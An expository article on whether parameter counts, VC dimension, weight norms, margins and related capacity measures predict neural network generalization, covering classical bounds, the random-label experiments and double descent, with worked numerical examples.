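# Parameter counts, weight norms and other capacity measures as predictors of generalization

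## What capacity measures are meant to predict

A capacity measure is a number, computed from a neural network's architecture, weights or training, that should rise with the network's error on data it has not seen. The best-known one is the parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in the network. Others measure how large the weights have become, or how quickly performance declines when they are changed slightly. The idea comes from statistical learning theory and goes back to the 1970s. A network with a lot of freedom can fit the accidents of its training examples along with the real pattern, and those accidents won't recur in new data. Measuring that freedom would show how far to trust a good result on the training examples. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) give two practical reasons to want this knowledge, which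 are to provide guarantees for safety-critical uses and to design better models.

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are networks that take an input, usually an image, compute a score for each possible label and output the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the correct label scores highest on a set of examples that people have labeled.

### Training data, source data and shifted data

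The medical dataset Camelyon17-WILDS includes the three kinds of data that matter here, which are training data, held-out source data and shifted data. Each image is a 96-by-96-pixel patch of lymph node tissue, and the task is to decide whether the central 32-by-32 square contains any tumor. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a version with 302,436 training patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. Another 33,560 patches from the same slides are held-out source data, which the network never trains on. Source data come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning that the same process generates them with the same frequencies. A further 85,054 patches, from ten slides at a different hospital, are shifted data, also called out-of-distribution data. The task is unchanged, but the images come from a different distribution.

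Shifts like this are common when people use a classifier somewhere other than where they trained it. *WILDS* (2020), the collection of benchmarks to which the tissue dataset belongs, also includes photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Ecologists train a model on some cameras and then want to use it on others, where the lighting, camera angle, vegetation and mix of animals all differ. Models do poorly on the new cameras. Shifts also vary in how much they affect performance, so the error on one shifted dataset may differ from the error on another. For *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab trained 100 networks on handwritten digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees. The networks did better on digits rotated by 15 degrees than on upright ones.

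### Errors and gaps

Training error is the fraction of training examples that the network labels wrongly. Test error, unless a sentence specifies otherwise, is the same fraction on held-out source data. Strictly speaking, theorists care about the error over the whole source distribution, and the held-out set only estimates it. The estimate is usually very good. For a classifier chosen without looking at the $n$ held-out examples, the true error exceeds the measured one by at most

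$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives. With 33,560 examples and 95 percent confidence, that comes to 0.7 percentage points. (This assumes independent examples, which patches from the same slide are not quite.)

The formula fails for the training data, because training chose the weights to suit exactly those examples. Training error therefore tends to be too flattering, and the amount of flattery has a name. The **generalization gap** is the error on held-out source data minus the error on the training data. The **shifted gap** is the error on shifted data minus the error on the training data. Rearranging the first definition gives an identity that the textbook calls tautological yet important:

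test error = training error + generalization gap.

Most of the theory is about the gap. A person using the classifier cares about the error. The two can disagree about which model is better, as these invented numbers show:

| | Training error | Test error | Error on shifted data | Generalization gap | Shifted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 15% | 24% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Model B | 0% | 8% | 20% | 8 points | 20 points |

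Model B has the larger gap on both kinds of data but the lower error on both. A capacity measure that predicted gaps perfectly would rank Model A above Model B, and a hospital that chose Model A on that basis would misread nearly twice as many patches from its own slides. The measure would have correctly predicted how much worse each model does on new data than on its training data, but the hospital needed to know each model's error on new data.

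The disagreement disappears when all the models have the same training error, since the gap and the test error then differ by a constant. Jiang and colleagues came close to this by training their networks until the training loss reached a fixed low value, at which point nearly all of them labeled more than 99 percent of the training images correctly. Vedantam and colleagues avoided the issue by comparing their measures directly with the error on shifted data. Results from different studies may not be comparable if the studies predict different quantities.

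A held-out set gives the test error to within a point, but Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that this estimate depends on every detail of one trained network, and so doesn't explain what would happen with a wider network or a different learning rate. VC dimension, a classical measure defined below, depends on so few details that explanations built on it get the effects of width and depth wrong. A useful theory has to depend on more details than VC dimension but fewer than the held-out estimate. Capacity measures also have a more practical use when the data shift, because labeled examples from a new hospital, for instance, may not exist yet.

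### Where the numbers come from

Some capacity measures depend only on the architecture, so researchers can compute them before training. Examples are the parameter count and the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points into any two groups if the points don't lie in a row, but no set of four points allows this, so the VC dimension of these lines is three. For deep networks, researchers use upper bounds on the VC dimension instead of the exact value. These measures are the same for two networks that share an architecture but were trained with different learning rates, even if their errors differ.

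Other measures need the trained weights. A norm measures the overall size of the weights. The simplest is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, would have norm 5. The distance from initialization applies the same formula to the change in the weights during training. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If an image's correct label scores 5 and the runner-up scores 3, the margin is 2. Large margins should go with small generalization gaps, so researchers use one divided by the margin as the capacity measure.

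Each training image has its own margin, so the margins have to be summarized. Jiang and colleagues use the 10th percentile over the training set as a more robust substitute for the minimum. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses the whole distribution of margins at several layers of the network. Margins also need some correction for the size of the weights, because doubling every weight in a linear classifier doubles every margin without changing any predicted label. Dividing the smallest margin by the norm of the weights removes this effect and gives the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

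Sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the trained weights change slightly, is also computed from the trained network. So are many versions of the PAC-Bayes bound, which grows as the trained weights get further from a guess fixed before training.

Some measures come from the training process, such as how quickly the loss fell or how noisy the gradients were. The gradients determine which way the training algorithm adjusts each weight.

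Authors draw the borders between these groups in different places. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) uses norm-based, sharpness-based and noise-based groups. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses six categories, including two not described above, information criteria and calibration. Information criteria are older statistical scores, such as AIC, that penalize a model for its number of parameters. Calibration compares the probabilities a network assigns with how often it is right. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, group all measures that require a trained network as "post-mortem" measures.

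Authors also differ on which data a measure may use. Jiang and colleagues rule out using a validation set, because a measure that used held-out answers would test generalization rather than predict it. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* computes every measure from source images before any evaluation on shifted ones. Vedantam and colleagues include some measures that use unlabeled images from the new conditions and therefore contain information about the shift that parameter counts and weight norms do not.

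### Scoring a ranking

Capacity measures have different units, so researchers usually test only whether a measure puts models in the right order. They commonly use two rank correlations to score this. Both range from −1 (the orders are exact opposites) to 1 (the orders are identical), and are about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Kendall's tau works on pairs. For each pair of models, check whether the one with the higher capacity measure also has the larger gap. If it does, the pair agrees, and if it has the smaller gap, the pair disagrees. Then

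$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Here are four more invented models:

| Model | Norm | Training error | Generalization gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 9% | 2 points | 11% |
| L | 20 | 3% | 5 points | 8% |
| M | 30 | 6% | 4 points | 10% |
| N | 40 | 0% | 7 points | 7% |

Four models make six pairs. The norm and the gap rank five of these pairs the same way. The exception is L–M, where M has the larger norm but the smaller gap, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The norm and the test error rank only L–M the same way, so tau is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. For these models, the norm looks like a decent predictor of the gap but a badly misleading predictor of the test error.

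When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.67 means 83 percent of pairs, and a τ of 0.2 means 60 percent, not much better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues use a version of τ in which a tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, so a parameter count scores zero on any set of networks with identical architectures.

Spearman's rho uses positions in the ranking. Rank the models by the measure and again by the gap, take the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks, and, if there are no ties, compute

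$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by norm and 1, 3, 2, 4 by gap. The squared differences sum to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Because the differences are squared, one badly misplaced model lowers rho more than several slightly misplaced ones. Values of tau and rho are not interchangeable, since the same data give a tau of 0.67 and a rho of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues report tau, while Vedantam and colleagues report rho.

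### Three meanings of "predicts generalization"

In the most demanding sense, predicting generalization means giving a numerically tight guarantee. A generalization bound is a theorem that caps the error on unseen data with high probability, typically at the training error plus a term that grows with capacity. If a network's true error is 10 percent, a bound of 12 percent is informative. A bound of 140 percent is vacuous, because error can't exceed 100 percent. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that almost all existing bounds were vacuous on the tasks and models of the time.

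A weaker claim is that the measure ranks models correctly. Vacuous bounds can still do this. Error bounds of 140 and 190 percent guarantee nothing, but the network with the lower bound may well be the better one. A tighter bound doesn't necessarily rank models well either. Vedantam and colleagues examined a bound on the error on shifted data that was much tighter than its rivals on rotated digits. Its rho with the actual error was 0.42 on the digits and 0.57 on VLCS, a dataset of ordinary photographs. A ranking score also depends on which models are compared. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that tracked only network depth, and was random among networks of equal depth, would reach a tau of 0.362 on their collection.

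The remaining sense of "predict" is causal, meaning that changing the measure would itself change the error. Changing a network's depth might shift both its norm and its generalization gap without the norm having any effect on the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the problem with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that multiplies each input by a list of weights to get a score and uses only the score's sign as the label. Its training rule picks the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. One can prove a bound on this classifier's error that grows with the norm of the weights. But multiplying all the weights by ten after training raises the norm and the value of the bound's formula tenfold without changing any label, so the error stays the same. The norm was informative only because, under this training rule, small weights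 indicate widely separated classes.

Deep networks behave similarly. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on small pictures of clothing and recorded its path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. At the smallest training sets, replacing one common training algorithm with another at the same learning rate reduced the path norm from around 100,000 to around 0.1 but barely changed the test error.

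Whether a capacity measure must cause good generalization or only predict it depends on how it will be used. Choosing among networks from a single training pipeline requires only a measure that ranks them well, and Dziugaite and colleagues warn that insisting on causal measures may exclude some that work across a useful range of settings. But someone who wants to improve a network by lowering the measure needs it to be a cause. One way to test this is to add the measure to the training objective as a penalty and see whether the error falls. Jiang and colleagues explain that a failure would be hard to interpret, because the penalty may make training harder or the training algorithm may already keep the measure low without the penalty. They instead used rank correlations in controlled comparisons, systematically varying the training settings across thousands of networks.

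## 1971 to 1998: from counting parameters to measuring weights

Training picks one classifier out of many, and the more there are to pick from, the more likely it is that one of them fits the training examples by luck. This is the basic reason to expect that larger models might generalize worse. Between 1971 and 1998, theorists developed ways to measure how large the set of classifiers is, first by counting parameters and later by measuring the size of the weights.

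### From one classifier to infinitely many

If we fix a classifier before seeing any of the $n$ training examples, its error on them estimates its true error as reliably as its error on a held-out set would. By Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the earlier formula for held-out data, the probability that this estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

The inequality no longer applies once the training examples influence the choice of classifier. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) includes an extreme example. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 otherwise. A classifier that memorizes the training examples and answers +1 to everything else has zero training error but mislabels half of new inputs.

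The remedy is to require a good estimate for every classifier that training could have chosen. If there are $M$ of them, the probability that at least one estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the $M$ separate probabilities, or $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

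$$\text{generalization gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates $M$, because $M$ enters only through its logarithm. With 50,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, going from one candidate to a million raises the bound from 0.6 percentage points to 1.3. But networks have far more candidates than that. If a computer stores each of a network's $W$ weights in 32 bits, the network can be any of up to $2^{32W}$ classifiers, and $\log M$ is about $22W$. Keeping the bound under 10 points then takes roughly 1,100 training examples per weight, so even in this simple argument the amount of data required is proportional to the parameter count.

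Mathematically, weights are real numbers, so $M$ is infinite and the union bound is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, solved this by counting labelings instead of classifiers. With two possible labels, $n$ points have at most $2^n$ labelings, and classifiers that agree on all $n$ points have the same training error. The true error still depends on points outside the sample, so the proof replaces it with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, which leaves only $2n$ points to consider.

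Let $\Pi(r)$ be the largest number of labelings that the class can produce on any $r$ points. For large enough $n$, the theorem is

$$P(\text{some classifier's gap exceeds } \varepsilon) \le 4\,\Pi(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}.$$

The exponential factor wins only if $\Pi$ grows slowly, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that there is no middle ground. Either $\Pi(r)$ equals $2^r$ for every $r$, or it grows no faster than a power of $r$. For example, a class that labels numbers by comparing them with a threshold can produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible labelings of ten numbers. The VC dimension $d$ marks where the growth slows down: for $r \ge d$, $\Pi(r)$ is at most $(er/d)^d$. Substituting this into the theorem and dropping a logarithmic factor gives the form that appears in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), where $c$ is a constant:

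$$\text{generalization gap} \le c\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Ignoring the small $\delta$ term, the bound doubles when the VC dimension quadruples and halves when the training set quadruples. It holds for every data distribution and training algorithm, so it also has to cover distributions that never occur in practice and classifiers that training would never produce.

### How many examples per weight

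For linear classifiers, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable weights. For other classifiers, the two can differ greatly. A classifier that labels a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(\theta x)$ has one parameter, $\theta$, but infinite VC dimension, because the curve can oscillate fast enough to match any labeling of suitably chosen points, however many there are.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, showed that the networks of their day behaved much more like linear classifiers. They studied networks of threshold units, each of which outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. A network with $W$ weights and $N$ units has a VC dimension of at most $2W\log_2(eN)$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they concluded that a network needs about $W/\varepsilon$ training examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$,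 or ten examples per weight for 90 percent accuracy. The number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon$ rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$ because they considered networks that already fit nearly all their training examples. Widrow had suggested the same rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler thought it worked fairly well in practice.

For a network with 10,000 weights and 100 units, the rule gives 100,000 examples, but Baum and Haussler's theorem requires 33 million. They called their constants crude and expected the real ones to be closer to 1. They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, any training algorithm given fewer than about $W/\varepsilon$ examples will sometimes fail on some distributions. This result concerns the worst distributions, so it doesn't rule out doing well on ordinary images with much less data.

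Modern networks mostly use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such networks are piecewise linear. For networks of this type with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest possible VC dimension $d$ satisfies

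$$c\,WL\log(W/L) \le d \le C\,WL\log W,$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants. Capacity therefore grows roughly as parameters times depth. Depth doesn't have this effect in networks of threshold units, whose VC dimension grows as $W \log W$ however many layers they have.

The construction behind the lower bound stores labels in the binary digits of the weights. A weight of 0.1011 in binary can store four labels, and the later layers extract the digit for a given input. Ordinary training is unlikely to find weights like these, but the VC dimension covers every possible setting of the weights.

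### A worked example

Take a network with a million weights and ten layers, trained to sort 50,000 images into two classes. With the constants set to 1, $WL\log W$ is about 138 million. Then

$$\sqrt{\frac{138{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000}} \approx 53,$$

so the bound on the generalization gap is 5,300 percentage points, which is vacuous. Bringing it down to 10 points would take about 14 billion images.

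Better constants wouldn't help much. The digit-hiding construction comes with exact counts of weights and layers. With suitable settings, it gives an eight-layer network with a million weights that can label a certain set of 10.8 million points in every possible way, which is more than 200 times the number of training images. Once a class can label $2n$ points in every possible way, $\Pi(2n)$ is $2^{2n}$ and the 1971 inequality can't bound the gap below 333 percentage points, whatever the data are. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) notes more generally that bounds based on VC dimension can become trivial once parameters outnumber training examples.

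### The U-shaped curve and Akaike's penalty

VC theory also seemed to explain how to choose a model's size. Its bound on test error is the training error plus a capacity term. As the model class grows, the training error falls and the capacity term rises, so their sum first falls and then rises.

*Statistical Learning Theory* describes the same U shape for the test error itself. It splits a classifier's excess error over the best possible classifier into two parts. The approximation error is the excess error of the best classifier in the class, and the estimation error is the additional error from having to choose with limited data. Statisticians often call these bias and variance. Small classes have a large approximation error and underfit, while large classes have a large estimation error and overfit. The total is lowest at moderate complexity.

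The survey's example of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, shows how fitting noise can increase error. Suppose the correct answer is always +1, but a random 10 percent of labels are flipped to −1 in both the training data and new data. Always answering +1 gives an error of 10 percent, the lowest possible. The nearest-neighbor classifier fits every training label, but it errs on a new example whenever exactly one of two labels is flipped, the new example's or its nearest neighbor's. This happens $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18$ percent of the time.

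An upper bound can rise while the true error falls, so the bound doesn't prove that test error must follow a U-shaped curve. Researchers later found very large networks for which the bound rises while the error falls, a pattern known as double descent.

In the early 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike put a price on each parameter directly. His criterion, AIC, applies to models that assign probabilities to the data:

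$$\text{AIC} = -2\log(\text{maximum likelihood}) + 2k,$$

where the likelihood is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data and $k$ is the number of parameters. The model with the lowest AIC wins. If one model has five parameters and a log-likelihood of −100, its AIC is 210. A model with eight parameters and a log-likelihood of −98 has an AIC of 212, so it loses. Its three extra parameters would have had to raise the log-likelihood by more than 3.

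Akaike's penalty estimates how much better a model fits its training data than new data on average, while a VC bound covers the worst case. For the million-weight network, though, the penalty is just as discouraging. Even if the network gave probability 1 to the correct label of all 50,000 images, its AIC would be 2 million. Guessing each label by coin flip uses no parameters and has an AIC of about 69,000, and a lower AIC is better. AIC's derivation assumes many more examples than parameters, so this isn't a fair use of it. But neither theory gave any reason to expect networks with more weights than examples to work, and in practice they often did.

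### Bartlett's alternative: the size of the weights

Vapnik had already bounded the capacity of linear classifiers without counting parameters. If all the data lie within a distance $R$ of some center and the classifier must keep every training point at least $\rho$ from its boundary, the VC dimension is essentially at most $4R^2/\rho^2 + 1$. With $R = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is 401, even if each input consists of a million numbers.

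Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, extended this idea to neural networks. A shorter conference paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives the main theorems. His starting point was that networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights, which suggested that the VC bounds were loose. His networks have one output, $h(x)$, whose sign is the predicted label. The margin of an example with label $y$ (+1 or −1) is $y\,h(x)$.

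VC dimension counts a labeling even if the network achieves it by a hair. Bartlett used the fat-shattering dimension, which counts it only if each output is at least a distance $\gamma$ on the required side of a reference value for that point. Let $D$ be this dimension at scale $\gamma/16$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies

$$\text{error} \le \text{share of training examples with margin below } \gamma + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(D\ln\frac{50en}{D}\,\log_2(1250n) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

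For two-layer networks, $D$ grows at most as $A^2p/\gamma^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $p$ is the number of inputs and $A$ is a cap on the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. This bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, so $D$ stays finite for a class of networks with unlimited hidden units and infinite VC dimension.

Duplicating hidden units shows why their number need not matter. If each unit is replaced with two identical copies, each with half the original output weight, the network has twice as many weights but computes the same function, and $A$ doesn't change. Bartlett's proof relies on the more general fact that an average over a few well-chosen hidden units can closely approximate a weighted sum of any number of them. How many units this takes depends on $A$ and the accuracy required. A huge network with small weights can therefore compute hardly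 any functions that a small network can't match to within $\gamma$.

Small weights don't help if the outputs are so close to zero that most training examples have a margin below $\gamma$, because those examples count as errors in the first term. Shrinking the output weights of a network with a linear output reduces $A$ and the margins by the same factor, so $A/\gamma$ stays the same. Bartlett argued that training on squared error tends to produce the necessary margins because it pushes outputs toward +1 and −1. For example, if the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4 percent of the training examples can have a margin below 0.5. He also saw the theorem as support for the common practices of penalizing large weights (weight decay) and stopping training early.

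Bartlett offered this as a plausible explanation of why large networks generalize, but it is much less useful as a numerical guarantee. With 50,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the square-root term already exceeds 100 percent when $D$ is 100. The guarantee also weakens with depth. When the inputs and all the weights are bounded, the bound on $D$ for a network with $\ell$ layers contains a constant multiple of $A$ raised to the power $\ell(\ell+1)$. The exponent is 110 for ten layers. Reducing this dependence on depth became a central aim of work on norm bounds for deep networks between 2015 and 2019.

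### A norm that predicts without being a cause

The earlier support vector machine example showed that the norm may not be what keeps the error low, even where a norm bound is accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues also use that example to show what a norm bound can explain that VC theory can't.

If there are far more training examples than input dimensions, VC theory is enough to explain why this classifier generalizes well. Any linear classifier that fits the training data would also generalize well, and the preference for small weights is irrelevant. But the VC bound gets worse with every added dimension, so it couldn't explain why the classifier kept generalizing equally well if the same inputs were represented with more and more dimensions.

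A margin argument gives a bound on the error that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Assume that some weight vector $w_*$ gives every input that could occur a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The support vector machine picks the weights with the smallest norm that do this for the training examples, so the trained weights $w$ can't have a larger norm than $w_*$. From this, Dziugaite and colleagues get a bound that grows with the norm of $w_*$ and shrinks with the number of examples.

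In practice $w_*$ is unknown, but a similar bound uses the norm of $w$, which can be computed. This bound might even match the true error, although rescaling the weights after training changes the bound but not the error.

The theorem covers only weights that give every training example a score of at least 1, so rescaling doesn't contradict it. Dividing the weights by ten lowers the value of the formula, but it also lowers the smallest score to 0.1, so the theorem no longer applies. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that the norm results from the data and the training rule together.

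## 2014 to 2020: very large networks that do not overfit

Under Bartlett's theorem, a huge network can generalize as long as its weights stay small and its margins large, but the theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces such networks. From 2014 onward, researchers trained networks well past the size at which parameter counting predicts overfitting, and test error usually kept falling as the networks grew.

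### Wider networks, lower test error

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). They shrank every image to 100 pixels, used no weight decay or other explicit penalty, and varied the number of hidden units.

On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to label all 50,000 training images correctly. Test error continued to fall as the network grew beyond that size, although on the classical account further units could only add estimation error, since they couldn't improve the fit. Test error didn't rise even when the network had more weights than training images, which happens at 455 units.

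Larger networks may have done better because they approximated the true labels more closely. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and changed every label that disagreed with its output. A network of that size could then represent the correct labels exactly, so adding units could not reduce approximation error. Test error still fell as networks grew beyond the size needed for zero training error, even after they randomized 5 percent of the labels. Adding weight decay helped slightly but did not change the pattern.

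They concluded that something other than size was limiting capacity, and guessed that training led to solutions with a small norm. They had no direct evidence for this, but they proved a theorem that links weight decay to Bartlett's bound. Take a ReLU unit whose incoming weights have norm $a$ and whose output weight has absolute value $b$. Its weight decay penalty is $(a^2+b^2)/2$. Multiplying the incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing the output weight by the same constant doesn't change the function, so the penalty can be reduced until the two norms are equal, where it is $ab$. Penalizing all the squared weights is therefore equivalent to penalizing the sum of the absolute output weights, with incoming norms capped at 1. That sum is the quantity $A$ in Bartlett's bound, which doesn't depend on the number of units.

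### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then trained the same networks again after replacing every training label with a random one. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The others are fully connected, with 512 units in each hidden layer. These are the results without weight decay or data augmentation:

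| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
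| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

(Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network during training.) All five networks reached 100 percent training accuracy on the true labels.

Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy had to be about 10 percent. The surprise was that the networks fit the training set anyway. Zhang and colleagues did not have to adjust the learning rates, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks could also fit images with shuffled pixels and images of pure noise. When they randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fit the whole training set, and test error rose steadily toward 90 percent as the share of random labels grew.

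The result nearly held on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.2 percent training accuracy on random labels. Trained on true labels without any regularization, the same network reached 59.8 percent test accuracy, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

Explicit regularization could not be the main reason these networks generalized. Random cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. Switching from Inception to the three-layer fully connected network, which has only 5 percent more parameters, lowered test accuracy by 33 points. Inception and the fully connected networks also still fit random labels when trained with weight decay, although AlexNet did not.

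Parameter count predicts generalization poorly, even among the networks in the table. The network with the fewest parameters has the largest generalization gap on true labels, 49.5 points. Inception has over 400,000 more parameters but a gap of only 14.3 points.

### What the random labels rule out

A generalization bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of training examples is the same for random labels as for true ones. Inception had no training error on random labels and a test error of 90.2 percent, so a valid bound of this kind has to allow a gap of about 90 points between training and test error. With the true labels, the actual gap was 14 points. Better constants or a cleverer proof wouldn't tighten the bound much, since any much smaller number would be wrong for the random labels.

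This covers the parameter count, the VC dimension and every other measure that takes one value for all the functions an architecture can express. It also covers some measures that look at the training images. For a class $H$ of classifiers with outputs between −1 and +1, the Rademacher complexity on images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$\hat{R}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i)\right],$$

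where each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In words, give the images random labels, find the classifier that matches them best, and average its agreement over many draws. Zhang and colleagues had more or less run this procedure, with ten classes instead of two. If a class can fit every random labeling, its Rademacher complexity is 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound is vacuous.

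*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment is evidence against the idea that training explores only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express. If training were limited to a simple class, the gap between training and test error would be small whatever the labels. Test error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would have been high too, but it was close to zero.

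The VC theorem remains true after this experiment, but it gives no useful bound for these networks. The experiment also doesn't rule out measures that can take different values after training on true and random labels, such as norms, margins, sharpness and many PAC-Bayes bounds. For example, if fitting random labels requires larger weights, a norm could distinguish the two cases. Researchers pursued this possibility in the norm bounds of 2015 to 2019.

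Zhang and colleagues already doubted that a smaller norm predicts a lower test error. They fit MNIST exactly with a linear method that picks the solution of smallest norm, and got a test error of 1.2 percent with a norm of about 220. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6 percent.

They also proved that fitting arbitrary labels doesn't take an especially large network. A two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any outputs on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction uses $d$ weights to project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same spot, then gives each point its own ReLU, which switches on just before that point. The first point activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so one can set the output weights in order, each to hit the next target. For the 50,000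 CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed a single curve that combines the classical U shape with the low test error of very large models. In this curve, which they called **double descent**, test error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the parameter count grows. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, where the model can first fit the training data exactly.

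Their clearest example is a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, so that training sets only the output weights. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST images and, when several solutions fit exactly, chose the one with the smallest norm. With 10,000 hidden features, just enough for an exact fit, the model was useless as a classifier. With many more features, its test error was lower than at the bottom of the U-shaped curve.

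At the threshold there is essentially one exact fit, and it may be contorted. Adding features creates more exact fits to choose from, some of them smoother. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting a curve through ten points. The norm of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000.

They found a similar curve for ordinary two-layer networks. With 4,000 images and ten classes, the peak came at around 40,000 parameters, or one for each combination of image and class. By the same rule, fitting ImageNet exactly might take about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had. They therefore thought the classical U-shaped curve described such networks better.

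The peak itself was not new. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it back to work from 1989.

### A worked example with 100 samples

In linear regression, exact formulas show double descent. Suppose each output is a weighted sum of $p$ independent standard normal features plus noise of variance 1, and we estimate the coefficients $\beta$ from $n = 100$ samples by least squares. If $p > n$, infinitely many solutions fit the samples exactly, and we take the one with the smallest norm. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) show in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent starting from zero converges to the same solution.

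The expected squared error on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, is the sum of a bias and a variance. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive both:

$$\text{variance} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & p \le n-2 \\[2ex] \dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & p \ge n+2 \end{cases} \qquad \text{bias} = \begin{cases} 0 & p \le n-2 \\[1ex] \|\beta\|^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right) & p \ge n+2 \end{cases}$$

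For $p$ between 99 and 101, the expected error is infinite. If the squared coefficients add up to 5, the numbers are:

| Features $p$ | Variance | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 11.11 | 0.45 | 11.57 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.50 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 |

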